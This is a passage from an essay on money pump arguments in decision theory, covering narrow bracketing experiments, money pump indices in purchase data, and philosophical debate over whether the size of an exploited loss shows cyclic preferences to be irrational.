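The second combination is exactly 10p better than the first, so nobody who wants more money should choose the first. But with real payoffs, 28% of 53 participants in a London laboratory chose the first. When the researchers showed 45 others the four possible combinations already added up, none chose it. In a survey of Americans that used hypothetical dollar amounts 100 times as large, the share choosing it fell from 66% to 6% when the choices were presented as combinations.

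Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost anyone who judges decisions separately can end up with a worse combination of choices than another that was available. They define a gamble's risk premium as its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. If adding a sure sum to every outcome of some gamble changes its risk premium by more than δ, then there are two independent decisions in which the person chooses a combination that is worse by δ than another she could have chosen. The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory.

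We can see how it works with the person who has logarithmic utility. Suppose she has $200 and makes two decisions without combining them.

1. She can take a sure $9 or a coin toss that loses her $50 or wins her $90. At her level of wealth, the toss is worth $8.57 to her, so she takes the $9.
2. She can take a sure $817 or a coin toss that wins her $750 or $890. This is the first toss with $800 added to each outcome. It is worth $817.60 to her, so she takes the toss.

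Her total gain is $759 or $899, with equal chances. If she had made the opposite choice each time, it would have been $767 or $907, which is $8 more in either case. The toss bothers her less when it comes with an extra $800, so she pays to avoid it in the first decision and accepts it on worse terms in the second.

A person with constant absolute risk aversion cannot lose money this way, because adding a sure sum never changes her risk premiums. Among people who obey expected utility theory, only those with constant absolute risk aversion can safely judge every decision separately. For most other common utility functions, the possible loss grows without limit as the sums increase, though Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that people may be less likely to judge decisions separately when the stakes are very large. They also show that someone can lose money this way even if she mostly considers the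 total and gives only a little weight to separate judgments.

Stability helps the dean repeat his money pump, but it protects people who judge gambles separately. This doesn't make unstable preferences irrational, since the person with logarithmic utility would lose nothing if she considered both decisions together.

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89% of people bracket narrowly. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so we shouldn't rely on the exact figure. Also, a person who chooses the worse combination didn't fully consider the two decisions together, but may have partly done so. In another of their examples, 29% of people chose the worse combination even when they saw all the combinations added up, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

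Narrow bracketing could also make a long pump easier to run, since someone who ignores her earlier payments behaves much as if her preferences were stable. In the experiments with small added sums, the extra money was part of the options people were comparing. Urminsky and Kivetz suggest that its effect may weaken or disappear once people are used to it and see it as separate from the options. The dean's earlier charges are separate in this way, so his victims may keep trading longer than we would expect from those experiments, at least until they see how much they have lost in total.

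### Money pumps in purchase data

Economists also look for money pumps in records of what people buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) begins with an example of two purchases, which we can describe using fruit. In week 1, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears. In week 2, the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear.

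| | One apple and two pears | Two apples and one pear |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in week 1 | $5 (what she buys) | $4 |
| Cost in week 2 | $4 | $5 (what she buys) |

She spends $10 in total. If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, she would have spent $8. A trader who knows her plans can collect the difference. In week 1 he sells her the first basket for $5 and buys the second for $4, and in week 2 he does the reverse. He makes $2 and ends up with the same fruit he started with. (He needs to have a spare pear in week 1.)

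For a longer record, let xₜ be the basket she buys in week t, pₜ the prices that week, and pₜ · x the cost of basket x at those prices. The trader buys the same baskets in some other order, with basket x_σ(t) in week t. His profit is

Σ pₜ · (xₜ − x_σ(t)).

Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the largest profit an arbitrageur can make by choosing the order. It is never negative, because he can always keep the original order and make no profit.

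The total is zero exactly when there is some utility function U for which her basket in every week maximises U(x) − pₜ · x, its value to her minus its cost. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. With two purchases, it is easy to see why they leave the trader with no profit. If she chose the best basket each week, then

U(x₁) − p₁ · x₁ ≥ U(x₂) − p₁ · x₂, and
U(x₂) − p₂ · x₂ ≥ U(x₁) − p₂ · x₁.

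When we add these two lines, the utilities cancel and leave p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₁) ≤ 0. The left side is the trader's profit from swapping the baskets.

Quasilinear preferences are also stable under uniform changes in money. If the shopper gets another $100 whatever she buys, the value of every option rises by 100, and their order stays the same. Conversely, if her preferences and indifferences are both stable, her preferences are quasilinear as long as they are transitive, she always prefers more money, and every basket is exactly as good to her as some sum of money. Let v(x) be that sum for basket x. Then basket x with m dollars is exactly as good as v(x) + m dollars, so she ranks all her options by v(x) + m. A shopper can therefore have a positive total money pump because her preferences are unstable, even if they are transitive.

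For example, suppose someone ranks baskets by multiplying the number of coffees by the number of cakes. She always spends half her budget on each. In week 1, both cost $1 and she has $20, so she buys 10 coffees and 10 cakes. In week 2, coffee costs $2 but she has $80, so she buys 20 coffees and 40 cakes.

She has spent $100. Buying the same baskets in the opposite order would have cost her $60 in week 1 and $30 in week 2, so her total money pump is $10. But she couldn't have afforded the larger basket in week 1, and she bought the best basket she could afford each time. The trader makes his $10 by buying ten extra coffees at $1 and selling them to her a week later at $2. He would profit in the same way from anyone who wanted more coffee after its price went up.

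The result depends on her getting richer. If she had still had only $20 in week 2, she would have bought 5 coffees and 10 cakes, and the trader would have lost $5 by swapping the baskets. Quasilinear preferences rule out income effects, which are changes in what someone buys because their budget is larger. Lanier and colleagues also show that the total is zero exactly when the shopper acts as if she had one budget for the whole period and used it to maximise the sum of her weekly utilities. Someone who can't borrow against next week's income may be unable to do this, even if she chooses sensibly.

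An earlier measure, published in 2011 by Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum, does not have this problem. Lanier and colleagues explain that it counts only cycles of purchases that conflict with ordinary utility maximisation, and averages the amount a trader could make from them. The fruit shopper has such a cycle, because each week she passed up a cheaper basket that she bought in another week at a higher price. The coffee drinker has none, so by this measure nobody can pump her. The older measure is therefore better for judging whether someone's preferences are cyclic.

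The total money pump is more useful for measuring how far someone is from having quasilinear preferences. Lanier and colleagues prove that it equals the smallest net value, after costs, that the person could have wasted under any utility function. If the fruit shopper values both baskets equally, she wastes $1 each week. If she values the first basket $1 more, she wastes nothing in week 1 but $2 in week 2. No pair of values brings the total below $2. Roy Allen and John Rehbeck proposed this measure of waste, and in a 2026 paper they show how to compute it by linear programming.

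The July 2026 version of the paper by Lanier and colleagues also covers records that go on indefinitely. It shows that if the probabilities governing prices and purchases stay fixed, a trader who knows how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can make as much per week in the long run as someone who foresees everything. His small profits can add up to any sum, as long as the shopper's habits stay the same.

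These habits could come from a mistake about prices. Lanier and colleagues consider shoppers who choose the best basket for the prices they have in mind, which may be out of date. If fruit prices switch every week and our shopper always goes by last week's prices, she will buy more of each fruit when it is expensive, as in the example. Her preferences could then be transitive and stable, and she could stop losing money by checking the current prices.

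## Judging what the size of the loss shows

Economists who look for money pumps in purchase data treat a larger loss as a sign of less consistent choices. Philosophers disagree about whether the size matters at all. In 1974, Burros complained that cyclic preferences need not cost a person more than a negligible sum. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that any payment for something the person could have kept for free is enough for the argument. Gustafsson agrees with Schick that the exploitation is the sign of irrationality, whatever the amount. He says so in a note to the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, although that pump takes over a million dollars. To decide who is right, we need to know what the loss is supposed to show.

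### Harm or structure

Suppose cyclic preferences are bad because they cost people money. The expected cost is then the chance of meeting an exploiter multiplied by the amount he takes. If the candidate has one chance in a million of meeting such a dean, a pump that takes a cent costs her a millionth of a cent on average. A pump that takes a million dollars costs her a dollar on average, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon sorting out her preferences. Levy quotes David Lewis making a similar point about people who accept losing combinations of bets. There aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around to offer them, and anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him.

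Burros's complaint is good if the argument is about harm. The ruinous pump answers it only for people whose preferences are stable enough. Someone who would never pay more than $40 in total has little reason to worry about her cyclic preferences.

But Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. His treatment of missed gains shows this. A person who passes up a free $20 ends up $20 poorer than she could have been, just like a person who pays $20 for nothing. He counts only the payment as a sign of irrationality, because in some infinite series of offers even people with blameless preferences cannot avoid passing up a sure gain.

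On the other reading, the loss is a sign of a structural fault in the preferences. Levy describes the candidate's vulnerability as "indicative, not constitutive" of the fault. Lewis thought that a person who accepts a losing combination of bets has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. A one-cent payment is as good a sign of a contradiction as a million-dollar payment.

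A larger sum might still be better evidence of a real person's preferences. If the candidate gives the dean a cent, she may be tipping him or paying to end the conversation. It is hard to explain a million dollars that way. But in the argument we stipulate her preferences, so we don't need evidence of them.

### Does a larger loss mean a worse fault?

The size of the loss might also measure how irrational the preferences are. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) covers one such measure, the older of the two discussed earlier for purchase data. In its example, a shopper makes three purchases, costing $11, $9 and $15, and a trader can profit from three of the five possible cycles among them.

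| Purchases in the cycle | Trader's profit | What the shopper spent on them | Profit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | $5 | $20 | 25% |
| Second and third | $3 | $24 | 12.5% |
| All three | $7 | $35 | 20% |

The average profit is $5, or about 19% if we use the shares. The shares are better for comparing shoppers, since doubling every price would double the profits without making her choices any less consistent. (The index is hard to compute for long records. Ten purchases already have 1,112,073 possible cycles.)

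The trader in this example has to work with what the shopper bought, so we can learn something about her from his profit. In the ruinous pump, the dean chooses the sum. He can take a million dollars from someone with a fixed margin of one cent by listing 100,000,002 offers, and the same amount from the Rule 1 candidate, who would pay nearly $400 extra for some contracts, by listing 3,342. The two losses are equal, although one cycle is far more pronounced than the other. A better measure of how pronounced a cycle is would be the total of the margins around it, which is just over three cents for the first person, if she would barely pay a cent at each step, and just under $900 for the Rule 1 candidate.

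### From one possible situation to all

Most people with cyclic preferences will never meet an exploiter, so the money pump argument needs a reason to call them irrational anyway. Gustafsson's reason is his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, under which a combination of preferences is irrational in all possible situations if it would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one of them.

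She would violate Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying an exploiter for what one could have kept for free. The argument for the one-payment pump runs as follows.

1. If the candidate has the preferences C ≻ A, B ≻ C and A − e ≻ B, the Upfront Money Pump forces her to pay e for what she could have kept for free.
2. Paying violates the Principle of Unexploitability.
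3. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, rationality rules out this combination of preferences, even for people who never face the pump.
4. Someone could have the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A without the preference A − e ≻ B for any e, but she would then violate the margin condition, which Gustafsson also counts as a requirement of rationality.
5. Everyone with the cycle is therefore irrational.

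If we accept the margin condition, this argument counts against the cycle alone, regardless of how the candidate would choose if she were richer or poorer.

The ruinous pump forces her to pay only if she has all 100,000,002 preferences on the dean's list. The principle then implies that it is irrational to have them all, but not which of them are at fault. To blame the cycle, we would need a step like step 4, on which anyone who has the cycle without the rest of the list is irrational for some other reason. For that to be true, rationality would have to require stable preferences, and we have seen no good reason to think it does. As far as the ruinous pump shows, a person could keep her cycle and avoid the charge of irrationality by having unstable preferences.

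The ruinous pump is therefore an argument only against combining cyclic preferences with stability. It adds nothing to the case against people who have both, because the one-payment pump is already a sufficient argument against them.

Much therefore depends on whether Schick is right that one small payment is enough. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, reports that Sergio Tenenbaum thinks being pumped becomes a problem only when it happens repeatedly. If Tenenbaum is right, step 2 fails for a single small payment, and we have to use a pump that takes more. The argument then no longer covers someone who has cyclic preferences but would stop before losing $40.

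Thoma discusses an example from John Broome that makes Tenenbaum's view tempting. God asks Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham cannot compare obeying God with saving Isaac, so either choice seems permissible. He starts up the mountain, reconsiders halfway, and goes home. He has lost some of his son's trust for nothing, but it is hard to point to an irrational choice. If he kept going up and down the mountain, we would be more inclined to criticise him.

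This difference may only show that repetition makes a fault easier to notice. Anyone who thinks that small losses don't count also has to say roughly when losses begin to count. Thoma accepts that principles of rationality can be vague in this way because of Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,000 settings and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at the top he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the lowest setting.

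Wherever he stops, one more step would have brought him another $10,000 with no noticeable increase in pain, so he cannot use a rule against giving up money for nothing to decide where to stop. Thoma suggests a further principle that one should not end up with an outcome that is unacceptable by one's own desires if one could have avoided it through choices those desires support. Size matters under this principle, since a few settings may be acceptable when a thousand are not. But she counts being pumped when one could have avoided it as a clearly unacceptable outcome, so even a small payment can be enough to violate the principle.

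### Preferences that change as the losses mount

Sven Ove Hansson, Paul Anand and Robert Nozick all objected in 1993 that people must be free to revise their preferences. A candidate who notices what the dean is doing can change her mind about the contracts and stop paying. Gustafsson agrees that this isn't irrational. But he says that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape, the money pump argument has succeeded, since those preferences were its target. Hansson suggests that new offers may cause the change in preferences. Gustafsson replies that in his pumps the agent knows about all the offers from the start.

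Having to give up a preference to avoid a loss does not always count against the preference. Thoma imagines a demon who severely punishes people for their preferences. They would have good reason to change them, but the demon could punish anyone, whatever they preferred. The dean only makes offers that the candidate is free to refuse, so the candidate's loss depends on her preferences in a way that the demon's punishment does not.

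Gustafsson's reply works against revision, but some people stop paying without revising anything. Suppose two candidates each hold contract B after paying $2,140, and each refuses to pay another $20 for A.

- The first used to prefer A − $2,160 to B − $2,140, and has changed her mind.
- The second follows Rule 2 and never had that preference. She has always thought that a person with $3,360 should not give up $520 of it for a higher rank.

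The dean sees the same refusal from both. The first person has given up part of the pattern that made her exploitable, as Gustafsson says, but the second has given up nothing, because her fixed preferences already covered what she would do at every level of wealth. Gustafsson's reply therefore cannot be used to defend the assumption of stability, which the second person violates.

Her preferences may still be irrational. Final outcomes include the money she has, so she still ranks the three original contracts in a cycle even when she can no longer afford to return to them. The one-payment pump would have worked on her at the start. The dependence of her preferences on wealth limits how much she can lose under a uniform list of prices, but the argument against her cycle does not depend on a large loss.

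### Sticking to a plan

The candidate might also escape by resolving to refuse every offer. Looking ahead is not enough by itself, because the upfront pump works on people with foresight. Gustafsson (2024) complains in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* that Tenenbaum in 2020 and Johann Frick in 2022 had still not taken account of this pump. The paper is written in words of one syllable, so the money pump becomes a "wealth pump" that takes "a small sum".

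Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, which we met as a defence of people who violate independence. If the candidate plans at the start to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump and sticks to her plan, she keeps A for free. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the dean proposes C, which she prefers to A.

She might refuse C even though she prefers it. Gustafsson objects, as he does in the case of independence, that she would be choosing against her own preference. A defender could say that she still benefits from the plan, since without it she would have paid $20. Gustafsson answers that by the third offer this is no longer the alternative. She can have A or C, and she prefers C.

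The plan might instead change her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, which is how Rabinowicz reads McClennen. Gustafsson replies, as before, that she then had to give up her original preferences. He adds that changing one's preferences at the start is an extra option that the pump doesn't include. If we included it, we could also attach a penalty large enough that she would not choose it. He gives much the same reply to the idea that a plan makes her unable to accept C, and points out that people can still break their plans.

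Gustafsson also considers a milder rule, that an agent should follow her plan unless she prefers not to. This doesn't help the candidate, who does prefer C. It might help the traveller who cannot compare Austin and Boston, because it would stop her from making a choice that costs her money. Gustafsson objects that dropping the plan doesn't seem irrational if the traveller doesn't prefer keeping to it.

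Rabinowicz disagrees with part of this. He says a resolute person still has to decide at each offer whether to stick to the plan, so resolving to refuse doesn't turn the pump into a different problem. But he thinks resoluteness is a kind of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can improve with practice, and that it is desirable but rationality doesn't require it.

If resolute choice is at least permissible, it threatens step 1 of the argument, because the cycle then doesn't force the candidate to pay. A larger loss gives her more reason to want to be able to choose resolutely. It also requires more resolve, since she has to refuse 100,000,002 offers to keep her million dollars and only three to keep her $20.

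Thoma argues that the answer depends on the standard we use to judge choices. Decision theorists usually judge them by the person's preferences between complete outcomes, and by that standard, refusing C and keeping A at the last offer is a mistake. Thoma prefers to judge choices by more basic desires, such as the candidate's desires for rank and for money. These desires conflict, and there may be several acceptable ways to weigh them. Keeping A for free might then be a good choice, even if she prefers C at that moment.

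On this view, paying the dean is still irrational, because it frustrates her desire for money and gets her nothing in return. But she can avoid it by occasionally setting her preferences aside, so she doesn't have to give up the cycle. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality requires acyclic preferences only of people who want to be disposed to choose in the same way over time and in different contexts. (Thoma calls this stability too, but it is different from stability under uniform improvements.)

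This is a more convincing defence than telling the candidate to be strong-willed. But it means that her preferences no longer determine what she should do, even when she is choosing between only two contracts. Gustafsson would say that they are then not her all-things-considered preferences.

### Describing outcomes by their history

Schick suggested another way to escape the money pump in 1986. The candidate may prefer A − $20 to B but still prefer B to A − $20 when she could have had A for free. If this history counts as part of her outcomes, she can refuse to pay without acting against any preference.

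History can matter to a reasonable person. Levy retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him only if he could have gone mountaineering. If we treat "home instead of mountaineering" and "home instead of Rome" as different outcomes, his preferences don't form a cycle.

But we could explain away any cycle in this way, and a ban on cycles would then forbid nothing. Gustafsson therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, so we can count cowardice as part of the outcome, but he can't rationally care for its own sake about which alternative he turned down.

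Gustafsson thinks the candidate shouldn't care about having been pumped for its own sake either. At the last trade of the standard pump, she can no longer have A for free. Preferring B because of the missed opportunity is like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive. At the first offer of the upfront pump, she hasn't lost anything yet, but Gustafsson argues that she can foresee that she won't keep A for free, so she should treat that loss as unavoidable.

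The last step is less convincing, because only her own later choices prevent a better outcome. Someone who dislikes being exploited might reasonably care about that. A large sum makes her dislike easier to understand, but it doesn't make refusing any more worthwhile. If she refuses to pay $1,000,000.02 for A, she expects to pay $1,000,000.01 for B instead, so refusing saves her one cent.

### Does the argument need any loss at all?

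If cyclic preferences have a structural fault, we might hope to show it without taking any money. Gustafsson tried this in a 2013 paper. The dean offers all three contracts at once, and whichever one the candidate chooses, she prefers another. Davidson and colleagues had reasoned the same way before they introduced the bribes.

Levy objects that the agent's preferences between pairs of contracts don't settle how she ranks them when all three are available. Maurice, for example, can happily choose Rome from the full list. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* argues that if a person's choices determine her preferences, a single choice cannot reveal a cycle, because it reveals only which option she likes best.

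Chrisoula Andreou raises a different objection, which Thoma reports. The argument begs the question if its premise is that we must never choose an option when we prefer another available one. A person with cyclic preferences cannot obey this rule when she chooses from the whole cycle, so anyone who thinks her preferences might be rational will reject it. The money would then be a distraction, since she breaks the rule whether or not she pays.

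Andreou proposes a less controversial premise, that it is irrational to end up with something that is just like another option we could have had, except worse in one respect we care about. Someone who defends the cycle can accept this, since it rules out only ending up with A − $20, not ending up with A, B or C. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability is similar but covers only payments to an exploiter, so the charge of question-begging doesn't apply to his later argument. The argument therefore needs a loss, but a loss of one cent is enough.

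Thoma goes further and claims that preferences between outcomes cannot explain what is wrong with A − $20. In the dean's case, the candidate prefers A − $20 to one option, B, but prefers both A and C to A − $20. She also prefers B to just one option, C, and prefers both A and A − $20 to B. Thoma infers that no rule based only on such preferences could permit B and forbid A − $20.

This isn't quite right, because the rule we used earlier for choosing from a cycle relies only on preferences between outcomes, yet it forbids A − $20 and permits B. Thoma may still be right that the candidate's desire for money better explains why the distinction matters.

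### Exploitable for good reasons

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences can be exploited, but denies that this proves them irrational. In his view, we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences, and a cycle might have good grounds. His most extreme example compares 100 options in 100 respects. Each option beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the last in 99. Someone who prefers whichever option is better in most respects therefore has a cycle of 100 preferences, each with overwhelming support.

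He compares this to a case about beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash her tomorrow into doubting a claim. If this happens, she will give the claim a probability of 50%, but she now thinks it would still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker offers her the following bets, each of which seems fair to her when he offers it.

1. Today, she pays $1 for a bet that pays $5 if the brainwashing happens.
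2. Today, she pays $15 for a bet that pays $20 if the claim is true. He will refund the $15 if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
3. Tomorrow, if it has happened, he buys the second bet back for $10.

If nobody brainwashes her, she loses $1 on the first bet. If someone does, she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. She is $1 poorer either way. Rabinowicz shows that she still loses even if she foresees this, provided the bookmaker adds a tiny reward for each bet and will make the last offer whatever she did before. Yet her present beliefs may be entirely reasonable. If the bookmaker multiplied every stake by a million, she would lose a million dollars (assuming she still cared only about average payoffs), and her beliefs would be just as reasonable.

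Rabinowicz admits the comparison is imperfect. This woman expects her judgment to get worse, while the candidate expects her preferences to stay the same. He also compares a person at different times to a married couple who share their money, and we can adapt the upfront pump to that example.

A couple own a red sofa. The wife likes green best, then red, then blue, while the husband prefers blue to green. A dealer first asks the wife for $20 to leave them alone. If she refuses, the dealer will offer the husband a free swap for blue. If the husband refuses, the dealer will offer the wife a free swap for green, which she would accept. Knowing this, the husband would accept blue, so the wife pays $20 to keep the red sofa.

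If each of them would always pay $20 more for the colour they prefer in these comparisons, the dealer can use a list of 50,001 offers to take more than a million dollars from their joint account. Neither has cyclic preferences, and both know exactly what is happening, so the size of the loss doesn't show that either is irrational.

Gustafsson answers comparisons of this kind in his reply to Brian Hedden, who compares a person at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. Such players have different preferences, as the husband and wife do. The candidate has the same preferences throughout and knows what she has already chosen, so we would expect her to be able to cooperate with herself.

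This difference makes the candidate's payment harder to excuse than the couple's, but it doesn't show what she should change. The buyer of Christmas ornaments, for example, has the same kind of reason for each of her three preferences. If exploitability makes her irrational, she has to give up at least one of them, but the pump doesn't show which. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) left open whether being exploitable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, and said that the question would need another paper.
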